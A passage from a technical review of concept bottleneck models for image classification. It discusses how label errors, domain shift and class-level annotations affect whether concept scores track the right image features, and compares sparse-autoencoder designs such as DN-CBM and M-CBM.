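Every picture shows three of the ten concepts, so a projection that always output "absent" would have a concept accuracy of 70%. The models with CLIP and DINOv3 labels score below that. Grounding DINO's 85% means an average of 1.5 errors per picture, and one error can be enough to misidentify the object. Schmalwasser and colleagues observed that the detector labelled "triangle" and "blue" perfectly but had trouble finding the other concepts.

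The oracle head can be accurate even when the yes-or-no answers about concepts are wrong. The simplest correct rule gives each class a weight of 1 on its three concepts, which amounts to choosing the colour, shape and texture with the highest scores. If the researchers' head works like this, adding the same constant to every score doesn't change its prediction. That would explain the results for the model trained on several objects that all share the concept. Its yes-or-no answers are no better than answering "absent" every time, yet its oracle head is 99% accurate, so the scores are probably in the right order but the cut-off is in the wrong place. This error would still matter to a person who reads "NOT red" in an explanation of a red square.

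### Random errors and systematic errors

A quarter of the labels in the fifth row were wrong, and the concepts came out almost perfect. Schmalwasser and colleagues explain this with a short derivation. Let a be the backbone's activations for an image, c the true value of a concept (1 if present, 0 if absent), c̃ the label used in training and ĉ the projection's prediction. For a linear projection with a standard loss, such as squared error, or cross-entropy after a sigmoid, the average gradient is proportional to E[(ĉ − c̃)a]. Training has converged when this is zero. With the same weights, the gradient for the *true* labels is proportional to

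E[(ĉ − c)a] = E[(ĉ − c̃)a] + E[(c̃ − c)a] = E[δa], where δ = c̃ − c.

The first term disappears because training has converged, which leaves only the label error δ. Since the loss is convex, the projection is also the best one for the true labels exactly when E[δa] is zero for every activation. This holds if the labels are perfect, or if their errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the backbone's activations. The argument doesn't strictly cover the label-free models, because their cos-cubed objective is not one of these standard losses.

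The researchers' example of a harmful error is a labeller that marks "boat" whenever it sees water. Suppose there are 100 photographs, of which 20 show a boat on water, 20 show water without a boat and 60 show neither. This labeller makes 20 mistakes. A second labeller that flips each true label with a probability of 0.2 also makes 20 mistakes on average, but the two sets of labels teach very different things:

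| Photographs | True label | Average label, random flips | Label from the water rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Water, no boat | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Under random flips, a photograph of an empty lake gets the same average label as a photograph of a street, so training does not teach the projection to respond to water. Under the water rule, the best projection detects water but is labelled "boat", and more training data will only make it detect water more accurately.

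Random flips do not quite meet the condition in the derivation, though. If the concept is absent, a flip adds 1 to the label, and if it is present, a flip subtracts 1. With a flip probability of ε, the average error is therefore ε(1 − 2c), which is +ε for absent concepts and −ε for present ones. The errors are correlated with the concept itself, and so with any activation that detects it. For a concept present in 30% of images and ε = 0.25, the correlation is about −0.47. The projection survives because of what happens to the average label:

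E[c̃ | c] = c + ε(1 − 2c) = ε + (1 − 2ε)c.

With ε = 0.25, the average label is 0.25 when the concept is absent and 0.75 when it is present. The flips halve the range of the score, but it still tracks the concept, and the midpoint stays at 0.5, so the yes-or-no answers don't change. A correlation between errors and activations is therefore not always harmful, but it is when the average label depends on something in the image other than the concept, such as the water. The researchers found no clear correlation between random flips and single activations, perhaps because no single activation in the middle of their network tracks a concept closely.

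The training-data column fits this account. The model with flipped labels agrees with only 75% of its training labels, as a perfect projection would if a quarter of them were wrong. The DINOv3 model agrees with 85% of its labels but has much worse concepts. A filter that keeps features that reproduce their teacher's scores, like the one in the label-free pipeline, would favour the worse model here.

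Random label errors can still do serious damage when whole bottleneck models are trained on them. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained such models after randomly flipping human annotations of the bird photographs. Species accuracy fell from 74.3% with no added noise to 50.4% with 20% of the labels flipped and 4.0% with 40% flipped. Average concept accuracy fell much less, from 96.5% to 85.4%, because the damage was concentrated in about 23% of the concepts. With 40% of the labels flipped, those concepts were 39.6% accurate and the rest were 98.6% accurate.

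The formula above suggests part of the reason. At ε = 0.4, the average labels for "present" and "absent" are only 0.2 apart instead of 1, so measuring the difference equally well takes on the order of 25 times as many images. The bird dataset has a few thousand training images, and many of its attributes are rare. Elements has ten common concepts, and its program can draw unlimited pictures. Park and colleagues also trained the backbone on the noisy labels, so it could memorize them, whereas Schmalwasser and colleagues kept theirs frozen. The noise also affected the heads. Replacing every concept score with its true value gave 99.8% accuracy in the clean model but only 53.1% in the model trained with 40% noise. Random errors are therefore harmless only with enough data, and correcting concepts later doesn't always repair the damage.

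### Estimating domain shift without concept labels

An oracle head needs the true concepts, which most designers don't have. For post-hoc models, Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a check that only needs the images. It relies on a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, the study of how models carry over from one kind of data to another:

task error ≤ error on the concept images + ½d + sampling term + λ.

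The error here is the concept error. d measures how much the backbone's activations differ between the two sets of images, and λ is the combined error of the best single projection for both sets. The sampling term depends on the number of images and is the same for every concept set of equal size. To estimate d, the researchers train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations. If it is wrong on a fraction e of new images, then d ≈ 2(1 − 2e), which ranges from 0 when the classifier does no better than chance (e = 0.5) to 2 when it is never wrong.

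The bound is a weak guarantee. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of images, d is 1.6 and the bound allows the concept error to grow by 0.8, even though always answering "absent" gives an error of only 0.3 on Elements. The researchers use d to rank concept sets, which doesn't require a tight bound. Across all pairings of their four image sets, d had a correlation above 0.9 with how much worse the projections did on the new images. They repeated the test with the bird photographs and Broden, the densely annotated image collection, after matching concepts such as "bill" and "beak", and found a correlation above 0.85. The second test had only four pairings, two of which paired a dataset with itself.

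The design of the test probably also makes d a better predictor of the damage than it would otherwise be. To imitate a designer with no concept annotations for the task, the researchers took the positive examples of each concept from one image set and the negative examples from the other. If the two sets look different, a projection can separate the examples by learning which set an image came from. The difference between the sets then causes both a large d and a bad projection, almost by construction. A designer who takes positive and negative examples from the same source, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe, avoids that shortcut, so d may predict the damage less well.

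The measure also depends on λ being small. Schmalwasser and colleagues assume it is because "stripes" means the same thing in both sets, but one linear direction may not detect stripes both in a pattern that fills the picture and on a small triangle. Checking this would require the missing annotations. A low d is therefore mildly reassuring, and a high d is a good reason to look for concept images closer to the task.

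### Two measures that rank the models wrongly

For surrogate labels, the researchers correlate the label errors with each activation and average the absolute values. The average was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, so they conclude that Grounding DINO is the preferred labeller by this criterion. The oracle heads give the opposite ranking, with 4% for Grounding DINO, 54% for CLIP and 78% for DINOv3.

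The three averages are so close that their ranking may mean little, and there are also reasons to expect the measure to fail. A correlation does not depend on the size of the errors, so a labeller with a few mistakes can get the same value as one with thousands. Averaging over all activations also dilutes a strong correlation with the few that matter. And the measure can't distinguish errors that only shrink a score from errors that redirect it, as the boat labels do. The researchers say that a projection becomes unfaithful only when the errors are both large and correlated. But combining size and correlation would probably not have predicted the 4% for Grounding DINO's model either, because that model also had the highest concept accuracy of the three.

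The other measure, in the last column of the table, is the cosine similarity between each learned direction and a reference direction trained on the true labels. Its values are plausible among the post-hoc models, falling from 0.96 for task images to 0.47 for the out-of-domain set. But it is 0.02 both for the model with flipped labels, whose concepts are 98% accurate, and for the model with Grounding DINO's labels.

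A likely explanation is that very different directions can produce identical scores. Suppose every image has activations (u, 0), where only u varies. The directions (1, 0) and (1, 50) then both give the score u, but the cosine between them is 0.02. A label-free projection starts from random weights, and training doesn't change the part of a direction that never affects a score. The post-hoc directions come from the same kind of method as the reference, which may be why they resemble it more. A low cosine is therefore almost no evidence that a projection fails to track its concept, although a high one is good evidence that it does.

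### Surrogate labels against human annotation

Grounding DINO was trained on photographs, and Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute its failure to the unfamiliar look of geometric shapes on a white background. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* supports this explanation. It compared three labellers with reference annotations on bird photographs, celebrity faces and Shapes3d, a set of computer-drawn 3D objects labelled with 42 concepts. The third labeller was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. Each cell gives precision, then recall.

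| Labeller | Drawn objects | Faces | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 32%, 30% | 58%, 65% | 53%, 58% |
| Grounding DINO | 18%, 64% | 56%, 54% | 97%, 90% |
| LLaVA | 13%, 13% | 69%, 67% | 92%, 66% |

All three did worst on the drawn objects, although colours and simple shapes are surely easier to name than a bird's markings. The bird figures for Grounding DINO also depend on the set-up, since Srivastava and colleagues had measured a precision of only 72% for the same detector.

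Better labels led to better concepts. On birds, the detector-based model's concepts had an area under the curve of 0.79, against 0.91 for a bottleneck trained on human annotations. Its species predictions were also somewhat worse (an F1 score of 0.60 against 0.69). On the drawn objects, where the task was to spot a red pill shape, the label-free model predicted well despite poor concepts, as it had on Elements. Its F1 score was 0.96, close to the 0.99 of the model with true annotations, but its concepts scored 0.31 against 0.99. As with the same paper's bird results, a value so far below 0.5 may partly reflect how the evaluation handled the scores.

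### True concepts in a refitted head

An oracle head combines the predicted concepts with the correct rule. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) includes the reverse test, which feeds true concepts into a head fitted to predicted ones. Its pictures show two types of cartoon robot, Glorps and Drents, and a known rule determines the type from body traits such as the shape of the head or feet. An ordinary bottleneck, trained on the right concepts with true labels, was 84.5% accurate. Its accuracy rose to 92.0% when the researchers corrected all the concepts with uncertain predictions.

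With CLIP's labels, corrections made a label-free model less accurate. Its accuracy fell from 71.9% to 60.8% after at most one correction per robot, and to 53.6%, little better than chance, with no limit on corrections. To find out why, the researchers rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. Accuracy dropped by a similar amount, although no answer had changed. The head had been relying on the exact values of the scores, which any correction, true or false, overwrote.

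The robot results also show that systematic errors by the person or program making corrections do more harm than random ones. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, compared with 11% for the language model's. The expert's mistakes were spread evenly over the concepts, while the language model's were concentrated on whether the robot has knees, the concept that most often needed correcting. The language model did no better than chance on that question. When the researchers swapped the two sets of answers for knees alone, the gains swapped as well.

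### How far simple shapes generalize

The exact percentages from Elements should not be applied to photographs, because the labellers were working on unfamiliar images and because an oracle score also depends on how many concepts must be right at once. *Measuring What Matters* illustrates the second point with Sudoku boards, which are valid only if all 27 rows, columns and blocks are valid. Blurrier images made each concept detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half. Detector errors would have less effect on a class that several concepts support independently.

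Elements also avoids one problem found in real data. Its colours, shapes and textures occur in every combination, so a labeller cannot guess one from another. In photographs, boats appear with water and birds with certain bills have certain wings, so a labeller has more chances to make the consistent mistakes that redirect a score. *Measuring What Matters* suggests that a finding from a synthetic benchmark should transfer when the real task shares the mechanism behind it. The refitted head's mechanism is very general, since nearly every sparse head learns its weights from the scores it will later take as input.

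Schmalwasser and colleagues provide some direct evidence from photographs. They compared surrogate labels with human annotations for the first 50 bird attributes, and the errors of CLIP, DINOv3 and Grounding DINO all correlated significantly with the backbone's activations. Randomly flipping 40% of the labels produced almost no significant correlations. However, the human annotations are majority votes within each species, so a labeller that correctly reports one bird's unusual plain crown is counted as wrong. These apparent errors depend on the species, which the backbone had learned to recognize, so some of the measured correlation may come from the annotations. An oracle head could not resolve this for birds, because nobody has a correct rule for identifying the 200 species from the 112 visible attributes.

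## Bird concepts that respond to the wrong part of the bird

Bird concepts need a different test from the oracle head. The bird dataset records where 15 body parts are in each photograph, which makes it possible to check whether a score depends on the right part. A score named "wing pattern" should change when the wing changes, and it should depend more on the wing than on the head or the tail.

### Saliency maps

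In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues used saliency maps to check which parts of the bird the concepts respond to. These maps use the network's gradients to estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, whether they trained the two parts of the bottleneck jointly or independently. For "leg color", none of the three saliency methods they tried highlighted the leg. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) also reports relevance spread over the entire bird, with the eyes most often standing out.

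These were a few example pictures, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspected that saliency methods might be unsuited to concept bottlenecks. Huang, Song and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from this idea in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*. They drew a 90-pixel square around the peak of each concept's map and counted a success if the annotated body part lay inside it. Over eight backbones, the average success rate was 12–26% for ordinary bottlenecks, 12–32% for label-free ones and 11–46% for post-hoc ones. On an image 224 pixels wide, a common size for these backbones, the square covers 16% of the area, so the lowest rates are about what a randomly placed square would get. Their own design, which scores concepts from separate places in the image, reached 42–71% with similar species accuracy.

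One of their examples shows the problem without a saliency map. A bottleneck gave a bird an 86.4% probability for "forehead: gray", and still gave 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the picture.

### Masking the named part

Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, made this kind of removal systematic. They define a concept's local region as the smallest set of pixels that is enough to determine the concept. If gⱼ(x) is the score for concept j on image x, they black out a region and measure

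|gⱼ(masked x) − gⱼ(x)|,

first for the region of concept j and then for the regions of concepts that don't overlap with it. A score that depends on the right place should change a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

| Images | Model | Change when its own region is masked | Change when an unrelated region is masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triangles and squares | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
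| Everyday scenes | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds | Ordinary bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds | Label-free bottleneck | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds | Concept embedding model | 0.035 | 0.034 |

On the bird photographs, masking the tail affects the "tail colour" concept about as much as masking some other part does. This isn't inevitable, since the bottleneck used the right position on the drawings in the first row, where the shape in one position gives no information about the shape in another.

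Raman and colleagues are more pessimistic about the drawings because of a second test, in which they searched for the change outside a concept's region that would move its score most. For a seven-layer network, they could move the score from one end of its scale to the other. But the search could alter pixels outside the region without limit, so it may have produced pictures unlike anything in training. Masking is therefore the better guide to what a model uses on ordinary images.

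They also proved a theorem that helps to explain the bird results. Suppose a model already predicts some concepts perfectly, and s clues among them each point to the value of another concept. Each clue is wrong at most a fraction α of the time and is available on at least a fraction β of images. Then some rule predicts the other concept from the clues alone, with an error of at most

α + (1 − β)ˢ.

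With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten clues, the bound is 0.02 + 0.028, or about 5%. The second term holds only if the clues occur independently. A model can therefore score "tail colour" accurately without using the tail, as long as the rest of the bird is enough to predict the tail's colour. How often it does so depends on the labels.

### Labels for a species and labels for a photograph

The bird dataset has two sets of concept labels. The original labels are per-image. One Mechanical Turk worker per photograph marked which of 312 attributes were present and how certain each answer was. Most later work uses the majority-vote labels of Koh and colleagues, which cover 112 attributes and are class-level, so every photograph of a species has the same labels.

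Saralajew and colleagues audited concept models on this dataset and found that the two sets agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Keeping only the answers that workers were surest of, about 55% of the total, raised agreement to just 84%. Some mismatches occur because a leg or tail is hidden in the photograph, and some because workers made mistakes. The vote also erases differences within a species, such as between males and females. In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the class-level label marks as absent.

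Bottlenecks trained on class-level labels match about 95% of those labels, but a model that reproduced the workers' answers exactly would match only 82%. A model can reach the higher concept accuracy by recognizing the species and producing its standard list of attributes, including those that the photograph doesn't show.

Saralajew and colleagues then tested how well the true attributes identify a species by training three kinds of classifier on the workers' per-image answers, without the photographs. The best, a small neural network, got 37.5% of species right. With class-level labels, an ordinary jointly trained bottleneck reached 72.6% and a concept embedding model 76.9%.

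They call the 37.5% a reference point rather than a ceiling. Each photograph had only one annotator, and yes-or-no answers discard shades of colour that an image model could legitimately use. The figure also depends on the list of attributes, since Yan and colleagues got 47.38% from human annotations of all 312. Even so, a model needs another source of information to exceed 70% accuracy.

In both models, most of the extra information about the species was in the concept scores themselves. When the auditors fitted a linear classifier to the concept embedding model's scores alone, it recovered 69.7% of species, about seven points less than the model itself. The rest of the information was in the vectors behind the scores. For the ordinary bottleneck, the difference was under four points.

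### How much a small patch reveals

To find out how it gets there, the audit varied how much of the image each feature can draw on. A feature in a ResNet50 can depend on most or all of the picture. BagNet is a similar network in which each feature depends on one small square patch. For every position (u, v) in the image, the auditors' model computes a separate vector zᵢ(u, v) for each concept i and compares it with a learned concept vector pᵢ. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

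sᵢ = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ).

They trained each version only on class-level concept labels, froze the scores, and fitted a linear classifier to see how many species it could recover from them.

| Backbone | Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species recovered from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Most or all of the image | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
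| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Moving from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches lowers species accuracy by 29 points but concept accuracy by only about five. Much of the species information in the ResNet50 scores therefore comes from outside any single patch. The smallest patches also remove legitimate evidence, because a nine-pixel patch is too small to show the shape of a bill.

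Training on the species task restores some of the information. When the auditors trained the 33-pixel model jointly on concepts and species, 55.0% of species could be identified from the concept scores, but concept accuracy fell to 70.6%. Margeloiu and colleagues had found a similar effect on knee x-rays. A jointly trained model with a single concept predicted the severity grade with a typical error of 0.44, whereas predictions from the true value of that concept had a typical error of 0.80.

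Saralajew and colleagues warn that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size. They also didn't test every combination of patch size, training method and other settings. They present the experiment as evidence about where class information enters, not as an exact breakdown of any published model's accuracy.

The locations of the winning patches show that the 33-pixel scores don't consist mainly of the named attributes, even though the 42.8% is close to the 37.5% that the human annotations support.

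### The head in place of the wing

In a BagNet, anyone can look up which patch produced a score without a saliency map. The auditors counted a location as correct if the patch's centre was within about 34 pixels of the named part, on images 224 pixels wide. They compared two copies of the 33-pixel model, one for each set of labels.

| Named part | Correct location, class-level labels | Correct location, per-image labels |
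|---|---|---|
| Head or bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model scored body, wing and tail concepts mostly from the head. Every photograph of a species has the same label for "tail colour", so a patch that identifies the species predicts the label at least as well as the tail does. A bird's head is usually distinctive and often in view. Per-image labels weaken this shortcut because they can differ between two photographs of the same species. They also made the task harder, and the model trained on them matched only 74.8% of its own labels. Its scores revealed 25% of species.

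The test covers only concepts that the model correctly marked as present, so it does not assess false positives. Tails and legs are also small targets, which may partly explain their low figures under both kinds of label.

Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, separated the effect of shared labels from that of wrong labels by using images in which every label is correct. Each image shows three playing cards, and each card is a concept. When the cards varied freely, 70–80% of the positive relevance for most concepts fell on the right card. When each type of poker hand always consisted of the same three cards, the relevance for most concepts no longer matched the card. For example, the two and the four of hearts only ever appeared together, so nothing in training distinguished them. The four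 of clubs appeared in two different hands, and the model did locate it. Accurate labels are therefore not enough to make a model respond to the right part of an image if the concepts always occur in the same combinations.

Real birds rarely depart from their species' usual combination of attributes, so *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) uses 38,400 generated pictures of birds from 33 species, each bird with one attribute replaced, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. People identified the new attribute 94.0% of the time. An ordinary bottleneck trained on class-level labels detected it 40.8% of the time and still predicted the old attribute 48.4% of the time. With per-image labels, the bottleneck predicted the old attribute less often (26.4%) but also detected the new one less often (32.8%). A concept embedding model had the highest detection rate of any bottleneck, at 45.7%.

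The unfamiliar look of generated pictures may explain some of these misses, but not why the class-level model reported the missing attribute more often than the visible one. A memorized list of species attributes would produce that pattern. Bader and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in CLIP and similar models. When asked to choose among the options for a body part, these models picked the new attribute 39–47% of the time and the old one 18–27%. Surrogate labels from such models can therefore contain the same shortcut.

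### Blurring the named part

The audit's last test works on any model. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird that a concept names and compared the drop in the concept's score with the drop after blurring a random area or an unrelated part.

The 33-pixel model with class-level labels gives scores from −1 to 1. Blurring the named part lowered the score by 0.437 on average, 0.355 more than a random blur did. The drop averaged 0.755 for parts of the head and 0.135 for other parts.

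In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the relevant part lowered the concept score by 0.034. The drop was 0.017 larger than for a random blur and only 0.003 larger than for an unrelated part. The blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so it removed something the model was using, but a person watching the concept scores would barely have noticed.

The 0.034 probably makes the scores look slightly less responsive than they are, because the scores are probabilities, which hardly change near 1. If the logit behind a score falls from 6 to 4, for instance, the probability falls only from 0.998 to 0.982. This compression doesn't explain why blurring an unrelated part had almost the same effect. The two models also differ in backbone, image cropping and scale, so the auditors compare each model only with its own control blurs.

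### Label-free bottlenecks and sparse heads

Most of the models in these tests learned from human concept labels, and the audited ones have no sparse head. The lack of a sparse head matters less than the use of human labels, at least for designs that fix the concept scores before fitting the head. In those designs, a sparse head selects some of the scores but cannot change what they respond to. If the "wing pattern" score responds to the bird's head, a short explanation that includes it is as misleading as a long one, and a person who corrects the score after looking at the wing overwrites evidence about the bird's head.

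A label-free bottleneck learns from CLIP's score for each photograph, so class-level voting can't cause its errors. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested such a model by blacking out a box around the named part in 300 annotated bird photographs. The label-free model's scores kept 87% of their value, and those of VLG-CBM, a detector-based model, kept 90%. Scores from the paper's own model, which was trained to use the right region, still kept 79%.

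These percentages understate how much the scores changed, because Jeon and colleagues first passed each score through a sigmoid, which squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The label-free model's sparse head uses the raw scores. Undoing the sigmoid on the published averages gives a fall in the label-free score from roughly 1.8 to 1.1, which would cut its contribution to a logit by about 40%. Jeon and colleagues also didn't black out an unrelated region for comparison. Raman and colleagues did, and for the label-free model the two changes were 0.053 and 0.052. Together, the results suggest that removing part of the bird affects these scores, but that it matters little which part. This is the most direct evidence here about a design with a sparse head, though it comes from a single dataset.

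VLG-CBM was trained with boxes drawn around the concepts, yet its saliency maps included the named part less often than the label-free model's (54% compared with 65%). Training used the boxes only to determine whether a concept was present and did not require the score to come from inside them. VLG-CBM also searches for concepts species by species, which makes its labels resemble class-level ones.

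None of these tests covers sparse heads on features that weren't trained to match concepts, but the same method would work there. Blurring the bill, and then some other part of the bird, would directly test whether the feature that Norrenbrock and colleagues matched to needle-shaped bills responds to the bill.

A model can identify most species correctly even when its concepts respond to the wrong part of the bird, so species accuracy gives designers little reason to look for the problem. Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, built a bottleneck with 12 part summaries, in which "wing colour" can use only the summary named "wing". Without any training on part positions, the summaries pointed to the right part 8.0% of the time, and the model identified 86.4% of species. With positions for every training image, the summaries pointed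 to the right part 70.4% of the time, and species accuracy was 88.9%. Positions for about 27 images were enough to raise pointing accuracy to 52.8%, so someone who can mark the parts needs to do so for only a few images. Even a summary that points to the wing may still contain evidence from the head, because the backbone is a transformer, which mixes information from across the image into every patch. Only blurring or masking parts of the image would reveal this.

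## Image bottlenecks built from sparse autoencoders

Several other image bottlenecks, like that of Schrodi and colleagues, use concepts taken from the backbone and named afterwards. These other bottlenecks use the latents of a sparse autoencoder, trained on the backbone's activations, as candidate concepts. The latents certainly come from the network, so most of the doubt is about whether their names are accurate.

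### The nearest word to a latent

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, used the cheapest way of finding names. They trained an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on CLIP's image vectors for CC3M, a large collection of captioned web images. Each latent k has a direction dₖ, the vector it contributes to the reconstruction. Because CLIP places images and texts in one space, the team could compare this direction with the text vectors E_T(v) of the 20,000 most common English words v:

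name of latent k = the word v with the largest cos(dₖ, E_T(v)).

DN-CBM fits a linear head, with a penalty on the size of its weights, to the activations of a sparse autoencoder's named latents. Nobody has to look at an image to name the latents, and DN-CBM uses the same ones for four datasets. On ImageNet it was 72.9% accurate, close to the 73.3% of an ordinary linear head on the same CLIP network.

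Each latent is named after the nearest word in the vocabulary, so it gets a name even when no word fits. When Rao and colleagues deleted "bridge" from the vocabulary, two latents for bridges became "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a famous arch bridge and suspension bridge, respectively. When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge", the latents took those names. A reader who finds "lisbon" in an explanation can't tell whether the latent responds to the city or to something often photographed there.

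A low cosine gives some warning that a latent's name may be unreliable. In a survey with 22 responses, participants looked at the top images for 15 latents, five each with a high, intermediate and low cosine. The lower the cosine, the less the images had in common. The team also tested the names on scene photographs that people had annotated for 102 attributes, using those attributes as the vocabulary. They divided the number of attributes in both the predicted and annotated lists by the number in either. This overlap was 18.3% for the latents and 22.0% for CLIP's ordinary image-text scores, so the autoencoder didn't make the concept scores more accurate.

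The names are good enough to guide an edit when the concepts are coarse. The team trained a bird classifier on photographs in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water, and kept five latents per class. Removing the latents whose names didn't refer to birds, such as "forest" and "beach", raised accuracy on mixed backgrounds from 82.8% to 89.4%. But the team found no latents for fine details such as parts of birds, and the latent named "plane" was active on an airport terminal.

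The concept names get much worse on specialised images. When De Santis and colleagues fitted DN-CBM to skin lesions, the two concepts that contributed most to its prediction for a melanoma were named "magnesium" and "ted". For a misclassified image of a great grey shrike, the main concepts included "kramer" and "flea". The examples may not be typical, because the designers of a competing method picked them, but a nearest-word search returns words like these when the vocabulary has nothing suitable.

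### Phrases from image descriptions

In *Concepts from Representations*, Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026) used a vision-language model to describe the 20 images that most activated each latent of a CLIP autoencoder. A language model then turned the descriptions into ten candidate phrases for each latent and rated each phrase from 1 to 10. The team kept the phrases rated above 6.

The rating removes vague phrases and those describing things a photograph can't show. It doesn't test whether a phrase fits its latent, because the prompt for this step contains only the phrases and the task. The prompt also instructs the model to avoid "shortcut features" such as unrelated backgrounds. If the backbone relies on backgrounds, an accurate name for a background feature is likely to be filtered out, and the explanation will suggest that the network uses more relevant features than it does.

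After this step Gong and colleagues discard the latents. They choose a set of phrases whose CLIP text vectors c₁, …, c_m can together reconstruct the image vectors, and write each new image vector I as

I ≈ w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_m c_m.

The numbers w are the concept scores. A linear layer with weights V then predicts the class from the reconstruction, so phrase j contributes wⱼ(V·cⱼ) to a logit. Each direction is the text vector of its own name, so the name fits the direction by definition, but the score may not describe the image.

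The same photograph can count for or against an orange beak depending on which other phrases the designer kept, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let "orange beak" have the text vector (1, 0), "yellow beak" the text vector (0.8, 0.6), and a photograph the image vector (0.6, 0.8). The photograph's cosine similarity is 0.6 with "orange beak" and 0.96 with "yellow beak", but its decomposition is −0.47 times "orange beak" plus 1.33 times "yellow beak". If "yellow beak" were not on the list, the score for "orange beak" would be +0.6.

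The explanations are also much longer than those of a sparse head. The method limits the number of nonzero scores for each image, but the search for that limit starts at 650, in a CLIP space of 768 dimensions. With so many directions, nearly any set of phrases could rebuild most of the image vector, just as random words can. The model's accuracy on ImageNet is therefore weak evidence for the phrases, even though at 84.48% it is slightly above the 83.90% of a linear classifier on CLIP's features. With the same selection method, phrases derived from the latents gave higher accuracy than phrases from a language model alone or from a dictionary, which is better evidence.

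In a survey about correctly classified images, 39 volunteers rated the top three phrases higher than those of an older method on visibility, fit to the image and relevance to the prediction. One of the published explanations, for a Tibetan terrier, begins with "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which is an odd description of a long-haired dog.

### From latents to new concept predictors

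De Santis and colleagues' mechanistic concept bottleneck model (M-CBM) also discards the latents, but it replaces each one with a feature trained to detect what the latent's name describes. It works with any image backbone. They built versions for the bird photographs, ImageNet and ISIC2018, a set of magnified photographs of skin lesions in seven classes.

The first step is to train an autoencoder on the backbone's activations. For ImageNet, the autoencoder had 8,192 latents for a layer of 2,048 features. For skin lesions, it had only 512 latents for the same number of features, whereas most sparse autoencoders have more latents than the layer has features.

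The second step drops latents that are rarely or never active. To decide how many could go, the researchers fed the autoencoder's reconstruction â to the rest of the network in place of the true activations a, and computed

recovered loss = 1 − [L(â) − L(a)] / [L(0) − L(a)],

where L is the prediction loss and L(0) is the loss with every activation set to zero. If the loss is 1.0 with the true activations, 1.2 with the reconstruction and 7.0 with zeros, the autoencoder recovers 1 − 0.2/6, or about 97%. They removed the rarest latents as long as this figure fell by no more than about one percentage point.

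In the third step, GPT-4.1 names each remaining latent from 20 images. Ten are images that activate it most, with the responsible regions highlighted. The other ten do not activate it, and five of them are chosen to resemble the active ones. These similar images can expose a name that is too broad, such as "animal" for the pet neuron. The prompt forbids class names.

The fourth step merges latents whose names have a text similarity above 0.98. This leaves 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

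In the fifth step, GPT-4.1 labeled images for each named concept. The researchers selected up to 500 images that strongly activate the concept's latent and an equal number that leave it inactive, spread across the classes. GPT-4.1 received them in grids of 25, together with the concept's name and a reference grid of the latent's 25 top images, and marked the concept as present or absent in each selected image. This produced about 1,000 surrogate labels per concept. On ImageNet, that is only about two labels per photograph, out of 2,648 possible ones.

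De Santis and colleagues add this step because they regard a name as "only a hypothesis" about what a latent does, and one that is often hard to test. In the sixth step they train a new linear predictor for each concept on the frozen backbone's features, instead of using the latent as the concept score. Each predictor is trained only on images that have a label for its concept, so a photograph labeled only for "indicator lights" and "control knobs" is used to train only those two predictors. In the last step they fit a sparse head on the new scores with GLM-SAGA.

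Suppose a latent is active on lemons and yellow taxis, and GPT-4.1 names it "yellow fruit". With DN-CBM's approach, a taxi would still score high on "yellow fruit". In M-CBM, GPT-4.1 should mark the taxis as "absent", and the new predictor learns to ignore them. M-CBM changes the feature to fit the name, as the label-free bottleneck does, but the name comes from something the backbone already responds to.

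### Accuracy, cost and agreement with GPT-4.1

The table compares the designs at an NCC of 5, which means that about five concepts account for 95% of a decision on average. The skin-lesion figures are averages over the seven classes, because most of the lesions are ordinary moles.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.67% | 75.37% | 76.15% |
| M-CBM | 73.70% | 70.14% | 72.18% |
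| VLG-CBM, every image searched for every concept | 69.12% | 64.63% | Too costly |
| Label-free bottleneck | 58.08% | 64.29% | 62.20% |
| DN-CBM, larger CLIP network | 48.12% | 42.47% | 60.23% |

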